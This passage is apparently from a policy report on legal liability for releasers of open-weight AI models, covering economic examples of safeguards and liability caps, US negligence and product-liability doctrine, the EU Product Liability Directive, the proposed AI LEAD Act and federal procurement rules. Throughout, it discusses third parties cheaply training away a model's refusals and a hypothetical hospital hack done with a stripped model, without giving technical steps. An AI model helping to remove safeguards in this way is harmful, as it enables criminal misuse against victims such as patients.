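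The result can change when some customers are much more dangerous than others. In one of their examples, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of customers do no harm and value it at $12.99, while the other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer isn't liable, it charges $10 and everyone buys. If it is liable and the customers have no assets, it must charge $13 to cover the production cost and the average harm of $3. The harmless customers then stop buying, and the price rises to $310, which only the dangerous customers will pay. For every hundred customers, the net benefit to society falls from about $296 to one cent.

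A releaser that gives its weights away can't raise its price to cover the expected harm or to discourage careless users. It can absorb the cost of liability, make the model safer, or stop publishing, which takes the model away from harmless and dangerous users alike. It could also keep the model on its own servers, where it can charge customers and monitor what they do. Liability therefore favours closed models even if the law treats both kinds the same.

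Many companies that use open models can pay for the harm they cause. Hay and Spier find that holding only users liable works better when few enough of them are insolvent. The argument for making the releaser pay is therefore strongest for harms that come mainly from individuals and small or anonymous groups.

### A safeguard that only the releaser will pay for

An invented example shows the size of the gap between what modifiers would spend on safety and what society would want. Suppose 1,000 people, each with $50,000 in assets, modify an open model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm. The total expected harm is $10 million. For $3 million, the releaser could add a safeguard that cuts each modifier's chance of causing harm to 1 in 5,000. This would reduce the expected harm by $8 million, to $2 million.

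If only modifiers are liable, each expects to lose $50 without the safeguard (a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50,000) and $10 with it. The safeguard would save all 1,000 modifiers a total of $40,000, so they won't pay $3 million for it. A negligence rule would hardly help, because a modifier who took proper care could avoid the whole $50, but an equal share of the safeguard costs $3,000.

If the releaser must cover whatever the modifiers can't, its expected bill is $9.95 million without the safeguard and $1.99 million with it. The safeguard saves the releaser $7.96 million, so the releaser will pay for it. The modifiers can pay so little that the rest of the example ignores their contribution and uses a saving of $8 million.

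This assumes that everyone leaves the safeguard in place, but some modifiers will remove it. If a share s of modifiers do so and are as dangerous as before, the safeguard prevents 8(1 − s) million dollars of harm. It is worth its cost only while

8(1 − s) ≥ 3, or s ≤ 0.625.

So the releaser will pay for it as long as no more than 62.5% of modifiers remove it.

Liability also has an advantage over a rule that prescribes a particular safeguard. Under the formula, a liable releaser would pay up to $7.2 million for a safeguard that 10% of modifiers remove, but only up to $3.2 million for one that 60% remove. The releaser therefore has a reason to look for durable safeguards, such as filtering the training data, and probably knows more than a regulator about which ones will last.

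But the people who remove a safeguard may be the most dangerous. Suppose only 10% of modifiers remove it, but they account for 90% of the expected harm. The safeguard then affects only $1 million of harm and prevents $0.8 million of it, so it isn't worth spending $3 million on. For a model that could help with serious crimes, this may be more realistic than assuming every modifier poses the same risk.

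The example also assumes that the releaser can pay. A laboratory worth $1 billion would itself be judgment-proof in a $50 billion catastrophe, because it could lose only $1 billion. Liability would therefore give it far too little reason to prevent the worst harms, even if it could easily pay for ordinary ones.

### When a liable releaser stops publishing

Even with the safeguard in place, a releaser under strict liability expects to pay $5 million, $3 million for the safeguard and $2 million for the remaining harm. If it earns less than that from publishing, it will stop publishing. Liability therefore changes whether someone does something at all, which is called the activity effect, as well as how carefully they do it.

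Releasers can earn some money from open weights. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of Alibaba, which publishes models and also charges companies for hosting and running them. But other companies can host the same models, so a releaser may receive only a small part of what its model is worth to the public.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes some benefits that don't reach the releaser. Speakers of minority languages can adapt a model to their language, outside researchers can find flaws in it, and users depend less on a few large companies. Suppose the releaser in the example earns $4 million from publishing, and the public gains a further $B million. Under strict liability, the releaser would pay $5 million for the harm and lose $1 million overall, so it stops publishing. Society would have been better off with the model if 4 + B is more than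 5, so if the public benefit is more than $1 million.

If half the modifiers remove the safeguard, expected harm is $6 million and the total cost of publishing is $9 million, so publishing is worthwhile only if the public benefit exceeds $5 million. If the benefit is smaller, the releaser is right to stop, and the activity effect counts in favour of liability.

Suppliers did withdraw in the case of medical implants. Vitek, a manufacturer of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had sold it a polymer. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that as makers of polymers and silicone left the market, patents for implants other than jaw implants fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. Congress exempted such suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents gradually recovered four to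 five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not weigh this against the injuries that greater caution may have prevented.

These suppliers earned little of their revenue from implants, so they gave up little by leaving. A company that makes most of its money from closed models is in a similar position when it decides whether to publish an open one. However, a releaser that withdraws leaves every earlier model in circulation, whereas DuPont could stop supplying its polymer. Liability may also have a narrower effect in other cases. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of medical devices, Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits led to fewer new products in the categories concerned but not in others, and that firms' patenting did not slow.

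### Softening the effect with negligence rules and caps

Lawmakers can make releasers liable without making them pay for all the harm. The table continues the invented example and shows the releaser's expected profit in millions of dollars, assuming the releaser earns $4 million from publishing and every modifier keeps the safeguard.

| Rule | With the safeguard | Without it | What the releaser does |
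| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | 1.0 | 4.0 | Publishes without the safeguard |
| Strict liability | −1.0 | −6.0 | Stops publishing |
| Negligence | 1.0 | −6.0 | Publishes with the safeguard |
| Strict liability, capped at $4.5 million per accident | 0.1 | −0.5 | Publishes with the safeguard |

Negligence works well here because the releaser owes nothing once it has added the safeguard. But the victims then bear the remaining $2 million of harm, and the releaser has no reason to stop publishing even if the model does more harm than good, as it would in the example if the public benefit were less than $1 million.

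Negligence liability also weakens as a safeguard becomes easier to remove. If more than 62.5% of modifiers remove the safeguard, it costs more than the harm it prevents. A court that weighed costs against benefits wouldn't require it, so the releaser could publish without it and owe nothing for the $10 million of expected harm, unless the court considered publishing such a model careless in itself. Whether it would depends on the legal tests of fault.

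A cap has to be high enough that the releaser buys the safeguard but low enough that it keeps publishing. The safeguard reduces the expected number of accidents from 1 to 0.2, so a cap of C million dollars makes it worth buying only if 0.8C is at least 3, or C is at least 3.75. The releaser at least breaks even with the safeguard only if 3 + 0.2C is at most 4, or C is at most 5. Any cap between $3.75 million and $5 million therefore meets both conditions.

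If half the modifiers remove the safeguard, no cap on damages will lead the releaser to both buy the safeguard and keep publishing. The expected number of accidents falls only to 0.6, so the cap must be at least $7.5 million to make the safeguard worth buying. At that level, the releaser expects to pay $4.5 million in damages on top of the $3 million for the safeguard, so it stops publishing.

Some proposals would reduce liability according to the type of model or the developer's conduct. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a policy analysis for the R Street Institute in which Wong proposes broad protection for developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who join a private oversight scheme be protected from civil claims over misuse by their users. This protection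 could be complete or a presumption that victims would have to rebut.

Such protection should keep more releasers publishing, but it helps safety only if developers must do something useful to earn it. If a developer could qualify by adding refusals that anyone can remove, victims would lose a defendant who could pay them and get little safety in return.

### When weak rules for modifiers backfire

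Making a modifier responsible can also change what the original developer does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a model of two companies to study this effect under minimum safety standards. Liability, like those standards, can shift safety work from one company to the other.

In the simplest version, a general-purpose developer brings a product to safety level a. A specialist then adapts it and raises its safety to b. Safer products earn more, and the two companies agree in advance how to divide the revenue. The cost of safety rises with the square of the improvement.

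Suppose revenue equals b, the companies share it equally, and their costs are a² and (b − a)². Each company gets half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it adds, so each adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49 and asks nothing of the developer. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will have to meet the standard anyway. Meeting it alone costs the specialist about 0.240, and its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and continues. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, but the product is slightly less safe than it was with no regulation.

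Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever costs have this form and both companies receive some of the revenue, a safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe. This always happens for some standard just below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway. A standard at or above that level can't have this effect.

Standards for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Even without regulation, both would have liked this outcome, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

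The backfiring result depends on how the market works. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that bargains over fees with several competing companies, and uses a different formula for the cost of safety. In that model, minimum standards never reduce safety, whether they apply to the provider or to its customers. But very strict standards may drive the provider out of the market, much as full liability does in the example above. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks and open-weight models.

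Open weights don't fit the Laufer model well either. Its proof depends on sharing modifiers' revenue, so it doesn't apply to a releaser that uses a permissive licence and receives nothing from them. The model also assumes that specialists can only add safety, while many modifiers of open models remove it. The model's warning is more relevant to a releaser like Moonshot, whose licence requires large commercial sellers to make a separate agreement. If the law placed a weak duty only on those sellers, and Moonshot shared their revenue, Moonshot might leave some of the safety work to them.

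### Foreign releasers and free substitutes

A rich foreign releaser may still be judgment-proof in practice, because victims can collect only from assets that a court can reach. Suppose the releaser in the example is abroad and has $2 million within the court's reach. The safeguard would reduce its expected losses by at most $1.6 million, so the releaser won't spend $3 million on it. The releaser could also move the $2 million out of the court's country and keep publishing. Liability has more influence over a releaser that wants to keep selling in that country.

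Free substitutes weaken liability even when the releaser is domestic and can pay. Suppose the releaser adds the safeguard, and 70% of modifiers switch to an equally capable free model without one. The remaining 30% cause $0.6 million of expected harm, so the releaser's expected liability falls by $9.4 million. But the modifiers who switched still cause $7 million of expected harm with the other model, so total harm falls by only $2.4 million, which is less than the safeguard cost. Liability therefore gives the releaser a strong incentive to add a safeguard that leaves society slightly worse off.

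If the releaser stops publishing and everyone switches to the substitute, expected harm stays at $10 million. The public loses little, because people can do the same work with the substitute. But if the substitute comes from a foreign developer outside the courts' reach, victims no longer have anyone to collect damages from. The implant study found a similar difference between countries. Foreign manufacturers had better access to foreign suppliers and suffered less from the withdrawals.

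Liability has a larger effect when other open models are poor substitutes for the one being released. If a domestic releaser withholds a model several months ahead of other open models, it delays both the harm and the benefits of the new capability by about that long. The public may therefore lose more from the releaser's decision to withhold a model when the case for liability is stronger.

Lawmakers could also make companies within their legal reach pay for harm done with a foreign model they profit from. *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses liability for commercial distributors, cloud providers, hosts and fine-tuning services that fail to provide adequate safeguards. Many of these companies charge their customers, so they can include the cost of expected harm in their prices, as Hay and Spier's economic model requires. They could also decline to offer an AI model they considered too risky,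 though anyone could still download it and run it without them.

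## Whether courts and statutes hold releasers liable

The economic argument assumes that a court would make a releaser pay for what strangers do with its model. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a releaser is liable for harm done with a derivative model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, cites some of the first injury suits over general-purpose AI, including claims against Character Technologies and OpenAI over chatbots that the companies ran themselves.

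Lawyers therefore have to argue from older cases about other dangerous things. Suppose a stranger downloads an open-weight model, trains away its refusals and posts the result under a pseudonym. A criminal uses the modified model to break into a hospital's network, equipment stops working, and a patient suffers lasting injuries. Nobody can find the stranger or the criminal, so the patient sues the original model's releaser.

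In the United States, a person injured by a model could bring two main kinds of claim against its releaser. In negligence, she would have to prove that the releaser failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. In product liability, she would have to prove that the model was a defective product. Some product liability claims succeed without proof of carelessness, but product liability law may not cover free downloads.

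### Whether publishing the model was careless

American law ordinarily imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Ramakrishnan argues that this duty covers AI developers whose carelessness enables someone else's crime. Judges can make exceptions for policy reasons, and courts have reached different results for different dangers. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory with anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty to market their products with reasonable care.

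Like the gun makers, a releaser supplies something lawful and useful to people it will never meet, and like the laboratory, it has sole control beforehand, since it alone holds the weights before release. According to Ramakrishnan, courts often refuse to make an exception to liability when someone steals a dangerous thing and the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe. By that reasoning, the patient would have a better chance against the releaser of a model with exceptional hacking skills than against the releaser of an ordinary one.

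Negligence law also protects people much better against physical injury than against purely financial loss, so the hospital might recover less easily than the patient. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to financial and emotional injury when a model itself behaves like a human wrongdoer. Someone who lost their savings to a fraudster using a stripped model would still have a weak claim.

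If the releaser owed the patient a duty, she must also show that the releaser took less care than a reasonable developer would have. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss would help her, because they show that a developer can find out before release what its model can do once its refusals are removed. The releaser could answer that hardly any other developer has reported such tests. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as conclusive proof, since a whole industry can be careless.

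It is harder to say whether publishing a model can itself be negligent. If no safeguard survives modification, the patient can't argue that the developer left out one that would have worked, so she has to argue that it shouldn't have released the model at all. Some scholars think negligence law rarely reaches that far, because it concerns how carefully people do something, not whether they should do it. Ramakrishnan disagrees, pointing out that courts regularly consider whether a risk that nobody can remove makes a product unreasonably dangerous to release.

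The releaser could then cite the benefits of publication in its defense, including benefits that earn it nothing, such as safety research by outsiders. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence lets a court count these benefits, so liability is less likely to stop a useful release.

### Which model the criminal used

The patient also has to connect her injury to this releaser's model. The developer of a closed model may have logs of the criminal's whole exchange with it, but a releaser has no logs from a downloaded copy. Police might find the model file on a seized computer, and the web page for a modified model often names the original, but in this example nobody has found the criminal.

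As Ramakrishnan points out, this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release. Publishing weights makes misuse easier and makes it harder for victims to prove which model was involved. Strict liability does not offset this advantage. Under negligence, a court would at least be more likely to find a developer careless if it chose open release without a good reason.

Courts have sometimes helped people who can't identify the company that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court allowed a woman whose mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage made by many firms, to recover from the manufacturers according to their market shares. This approach would be difficult to apply to AI models because, unlike DES pills, they aren't interchangeable and differ in their skills and safeguards. Download counts are also a poor guide to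 which models criminals use.

Even if the plaintiff identifies the model, the releaser can argue that the criminal would have managed the same attack without it, perhaps with an equally capable free model or an experienced hacker's own knowledge. This legal version of the substitute problem is most serious in suits over models that were no more capable than the alternatives. A developer that published a capability months before anyone else would find the argument much harder to make.

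### Whether more care would have prevented the injury

In a negligence case, the patient has to prove that the releaser's carelessness caused her injury, not just that the model did. If the releaser skipped its safety tests, for example, she has to show that testing would have led it to withhold, delay or change the model. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that AI models are so opaque that victims will often fail to prove this, and that developers should therefore be strictly liable.

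Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates how far judges relax the rules on proof. When a company fails to warn customers of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the customers would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further and said that if an act is careless because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

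The court was even more generous in an older case, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962). A sailor had gone overboard, and his shipmates noticed he was missing more than five hours after they had last seen him. The captain didn't turn back. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but the court made the defendant pay in full.

These cases would help the patient most if she had strong evidence that the defendant was careless, because judges tend to require less proof of causation when a defendant has clearly behaved badly. They would help her less in proving which model the criminal used, because the ship's owner in *Gardner* was known.

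### What a crime by someone else changes

Two strangers acted between the release and the injury, and the releaser will argue that only they are responsible. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a leading summary of American tort law, rejects this defence when the defendant's conduct was careless because the crime was likely. Under this rule, if publishing the model was careless because criminals might use it for hacking, the hacking doesn't excuse the releaser.

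Removing the refusals is just as foreseeable, because it is cheap and common. A releaser would have a better defence if the modifier had spent millions of dollars teaching the model skills it lacked. So a modification that takes little effort probably leaves the releaser more exposed to liability than a large one. The European Commission applies the same reasoning in its one-third rule for modifiers.

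Three recent Supreme Court decisions favour companies whose services or products other people misuse. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies had knowingly let the group use their platforms. The Court unanimously held that the companies had not aided and abetted the attack, because they had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in what it did.

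In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico claimed that American gun makers had helped dealers sell weapons to traffickers. The Court, again unanimously, ruled that Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. Knowing that some dealers break the law and failing to stop them was not enough. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), music companies sued an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew to be pirating songs. The Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, which requires showing that it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

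Together, these decisions make it very hard to treat a releaser as an accomplice. Moonshot or Alibaba gives the same file to everyone and knows even less about its users than Twitter did. The case is stronger against someone who removes a model's safeguards and advertises it for writing malware, because that comes close to the encouragement described in *Cox*.

*Taamneh* and *Cox* do much less to defeat a negligence claim, which rests on the releaser's own carelessness and doesn't require that it intended or joined in a crime. *Taamneh* interpreted an anti-terrorism statute, and *Cox* interpreted copyright law. The releaser could still cite the Court's reluctance in *Taamneh* to hold communication companies liable for every customer who misuses a generally available service, but it would be asking a state court to extend that reluctance to a different kind of claim.

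The gun case applies least to AI developers. A 2005 federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting to fit within an exception. AI developers have no such statute and would have to persuade legislators to pass one to get the same protection.

### When a free model counts as a product

American product liability applies to those who sell or commercially distribute a product. Courts have not settled whether software is a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal trial court treated a chatbot as one when it refused to dismiss the case. That early ruling concerned a commercial service, so it leaves open whether giving away weights is commercial distribution.

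According to Ramakrishnan, whether product liability applies to a model's release depends on the developer's motive. A company may release a free model to increase demand for its other products, as Alibaba may do with Qwen to promote its paid hosting. American product liability law already covers firms that give away products to promote other business, so Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably covers this kind of release. If the developer had no commercial motive, product liability almost certainly doesn't apply, but negligence law still does.

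Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would reach people who shouldn't be liable. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. Suppose a developer gives away a model that tells suicidal users where to find tall buildings, and a hobbyist builds it into a free app. If the developer is liable despite having no commercial motive, the hobbyist is liable by the same logic. Judges could make an exception for the hobbyist, but each exception would make the law less predictable.

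If product law does apply, it may make the patient's case easier to prove. Under California's standard jury instructions for one kind of design defect, she must prove that the design was a substantial factor in her injury. The releaser must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury also considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

If a model had helped someone make a biological weapon, a plaintiff might point to filtered training data as the safer design, since *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering withstood long attacks. A safer design would be harder to find in a hacking case, because leaving out cybersecurity data made Kimi K3.1 Pro only modestly worse at hacking. The releaser would also argue that its model refused to help criminals when it was published, and that the stranger who changed it introduced the defect.

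Product liability law has another disadvantage for a patient whose best evidence is that the releaser skipped its tests. Ramakrishnan observes that it focuses a jury on the finished product, whereas a negligence claim focuses it directly on the developer's conduct. The patient would probably want to bring both claims.

### Openness and control as defences

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that the ordinary reasons for requiring care still apply to releasing a model, even if the release is generous and useful to society. Many people assume that those who give software away can't be sued over it, an assumption Choi traces to charitable immunity. That old doctrine protected charities from claims by people they had injured, but courts have largely abandoned it.

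An earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025), compares donated code to donated food and blood. Under the common law, the rules developed by judges, giving food away rather than selling it does not change liability. Legislatures have since given donors limited protection. The comparison suggests that releasers who want protection should ask lawmakers for it and expect conditions.

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) proposes holding open and proprietary systems to the same standards, with a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict criteria. A university could then publish a small model for study without the same legal exposure as Alibaba.

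The stronger argument against releaser liability is about control, and opponents rarely argue that generosity should excuse carelessness. *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es by the founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, argues that each person should answer for the choices they controlled. On this view, model developers answer for how they train and test a model and whether they publish it. Product builders answer for which data and tools it can reach and when a human must approve its actions, and users answer for deliberate misuse.

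He compares this to Drupal. If someone uses the program to run a fraudulent website, the website's owner is responsible, but the Drupal project is still responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) also opposes holding developers broadly liable for downstream harm, and groups such liability with export controls and licensing as restrictions that governments should avoid.

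If a releaser skipped tests that other developers were known to use, Choi would say that giving the model away doesn't excuse the omission. Under the Drupal founder's control principle, the developer would also be responsible, because testing was its own choice. According to Ramakrishnan's analysis, clear evidence of carelessness may persuade a judge to be lenient about causation. The patient could still lose if she couldn't identify the model or if the criminal had an equally good substitute.

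If a developer tests its model well before release and a stranger later removes the safeguards, the developer's liability depends on what the tests found. Suppose the developer simulated a determined attacker, as OpenAI did, and found that the model added little to what people could already do. It would have a strong defence to negligence, because it had investigated the danger that the plaintiff complains of and had a reasonable basis for releasing the model.

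But if the tests showed that the model could hack at an expert level once its refusals were removed, and the developer published it anyway, the results would count against the developer because they prove it knew of the danger. It could then be in a worse position than a developer that never tested. A jury might even award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish conscious disregard of a serious risk.

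The releaser's own choice weakens the control argument here. The stranger controlled the modification and the criminal controlled the attack, but the releaser chose to make both possible and gave up any means of stopping them. A company shouldn't gain a defence by giving away control that it could have kept. The founder of Drupal partly accepts this, since he says the release of a catastrophic model may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. He would block publication only on clear evidence of mass casualties or comparable harm, which for him excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. The disagreement is therefore about foreseeable crimes that fall short of catastrophe, such as the attack on the hospital.

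Ramakrishnan warns against leaving liability to the courts. If test results can become evidence against a developer, the threat of lawsuits discourages it from testing and publishing its findings. Strict liability would only partly solve this, because proof of bad behaviour would still increase what juries award. He concludes that governments urgently need to require developers to investigate risks before release. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk are an example, and they would make it harder for a releaser to benefit from not knowing the risks.

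### Europe's revised product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The releasers of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 can argue that the older rules apply to them, because they published both models in November. A company that launches a new product built on either model from 9 December would come under the new rules.

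The European Union says in the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers and that information, including mere source code, is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether that exclusion covers weights. A releaser might claim that a file of weights is only information until someone builds a system around it. The patient could answer that, unlike source code on a page, weights are run by a computer to produce the model's behaviour, and that the directive also covers intangible components.

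The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, including when it is posted on an open repository. But a supplier can be acting commercially even when it charges nothing, and the directive applies when software is supplied in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data. A university's free model should be excluded, while Alibaba would find it harder to show that Qwen is unrelated to its business. Moonshot has the further problem that K3.1 Pro's licence restricts large commercial sellers, whereas the recitals describe free software as software that anyone may run, change and redistribute.

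A company that builds an excluded model into its own commercial product is liable for the model's defects, even though the model's maker isn't. This gives victims a defendant they can find, and one more likely to be able to pay. It also gives the company a reason to choose its base model carefully, because it can't recover the damages from a maker that owes nothing under the directive.

Even if the directive covers the releaser, the patient would have difficulty showing that the model lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect. That standard takes account of foreseeable use and some foreseeable misuse, but the examples in the recitals are children and distracted machine operators, not criminals. A model that helped a hacker may have worked as intended. The directive fits more naturally where a model harms its own user, for instance by encouraging self-harm.

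It also compensates only certain losses, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and damage to data that isn't used for work at all. The patient qualifies, but the hospital and anyone who lost only money do not.

Other rules also favour the claimant. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because a third party helped cause the damage. Courts can order the releaser to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the AI Act's duty to evaluate models with systemic risk counts as such a requirement, a releaser that skipped the evaluation could start the case with its model presumed defective. A releaser also can't avoid liability by disclaiming it in its copyright licence.

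### Modifiers under the European directive

The releaser's best defence would be that the defect arose after it published the model. But that defence fails if the defect came from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, and the European Union's definition of control includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. An open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model, so the definition, read literally, could make a releaser liable for almost anything that strangers do to its weights.

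The recitals offer some protection against this reading. Under them, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a third party's component merely by making it technically possible to add one, or by not prohibiting it. But a licence grants a legal right to modify, which goes further than not prohibiting modification. If courts accepted the literal reading, releasers would probably add a clause against removing safeguards, which would improve their legal position but wouldn't stop a determined modifier.

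Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as a manufacturer, unless they prove that the damage came from a part they didn't change. This rule could apply to a business like Venice.ai, which commissioned a stripped Mistral model. Venice.ai could also count as a manufacturer simply because it had the model made. The directive probably wouldn't cover an anonymous volunteer who posts a stripped model for free.

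Where product-safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial only if it increases or alters the risk and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment. A careful releaser of an open model will foresee that people will strip out the model's refusals. Recording this in the risk assessment may prevent the change from counting as substantial, which would make it harder to hold the modifier liable under this rule.

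If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue its EU importer or authorised representative. The representatives that foreign providers appoint under the AI Act may therefore become defendants. But someone who downloads a model directly from a foreign releaser may have no importer to sue, and a releaser that ignores the AI Act won't have appointed a representative.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to prove that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A victim whose claim falls outside the product rules must now rely on the ordinary law of each member state. Hyperdimensional's *How Should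 AI Liability Work* goes too far in suggesting that Europe's product rules cover neither open-source software nor AI systems, because the directive that treats AI providers as manufacturers is separate from the withdrawn proposal.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill introduced by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle more of these questions in the patient's favour. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury. It has no exemption for open-source or non-commercial models, so Ramakrishnan's question about motive would matter much less.

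The bill combines the two kinds of claim. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care over design or warnings. Even if it had taken all possible care, it would also be strictly liable for a defective model that was unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way, so good testing alone wouldn't protect a releaser. For claims about careless design, though, the patient would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the model's design was manifestly unreasonable.

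A deployer (anyone who uses or operates a model) who substantially modified it would be liable as a developer. The original developer would then escape strict liability for harm caused solely by that change. But a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Most releasers authorise modification in their licences, and all of them can anticipate that users will remove a model's refusals. As in Europe, a releaser would therefore struggle to use the most common modification as a defence. A modifier who made an unexpected change would be easier to hold liable, if they could be found.

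The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. Without one, a developer could not lawfully deploy its models there, and the Attorney General could ask a court to block deployment. Such an order could work against a hosted service, but it would come too late for a model that Americans have already downloaded.

The rule on absent developers would probably matter more in practice. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place, to the same extent. An American company that ran a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot for its customers could have to pay for Moonshot's mistakes as well as its own, and might recover little of that money from Moonshot despite having a right to it. Businesses would therefore have a strong reason to prefer models from developers that American courts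 can reach. The criminal who attacked the hospital would also be a deployer, but the rule would not make suing him any more useful to the patient.

The bill had made little progress by mid-2026. The latest action listed on wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, is the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. A larger AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes a part with nearly the same headings, so the proposal could also advance as part of that bill. If the AI LEAD Act passed in its present form, it would apply to any suit filed afterwards, even over harm that had already happened. Releasers could face claims over models they published years earlier and can no longer change.

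## Procurement rules and what buyers can demand of open-weight models

Liability applies after a model has harmed someone, whereas a buyer can set conditions before it pays. The buyer writes a required property into the contract. The seller attests that its product has the property or lets the buyer test it, and the buyer can withhold payment if the product falls short. A government can therefore demand things that no law requires, but only from companies that want to sell to it.

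### The American "unbiased AI" conditions

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to write two conditions into every new contract for a large language model. The model must be "truth-seeking", meaning accurate and open about uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so its developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

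The memorandum implements the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* and adds to OMB's general AI purchasing memo of April 2025. It exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, its filters, any training done outside the United States and the results of bias tests. In one such test, the seller compares the model's answers to pairs of political prompts.

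The government-wide procurement rules cover only accuracy and political slant, not whether a model would help a criminal. An agency could add a condition that the model refuse to help with hacking.

### An integrator's contract for a fine-tuned model

Suppose a software company wants to sell the US Department of Energy a tool that answers staff questions about technical documents. The company is an integrator, meaning it builds products from parts that others made. It downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on sample documents and adds a search function.

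The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff, sets out the steps for buying and testing an AI tool. The office that wants the tool first assesses its likely effects on matters such as privacy and security. The request for bids states a minimum accuracy and asks for a plan to test for bias. The tool must pass tests of accuracy, bias and security before staff start using it.

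The integrator must check every year that the tool still complies and warn the department before making important changes. If the department finds a serious failure, it sends a notice with a deadline to fix it. An integrator that misses the deadline can lose payment for the affected work and eventually the contract, and the failure can count against it when it bids for other federal work.

The integrator must also warrant that the whole system, including a base model it had no part in pretraining, came from processes reasonably designed to produce factual answers. It must disclose its own fine-tuning on request and explain how this is likely to affect the model's behaviour. The clause binds subcontractors at every level, but a releaser that only posted the model for anyone to download isn't a subcontractor and has made no commitments to the department.

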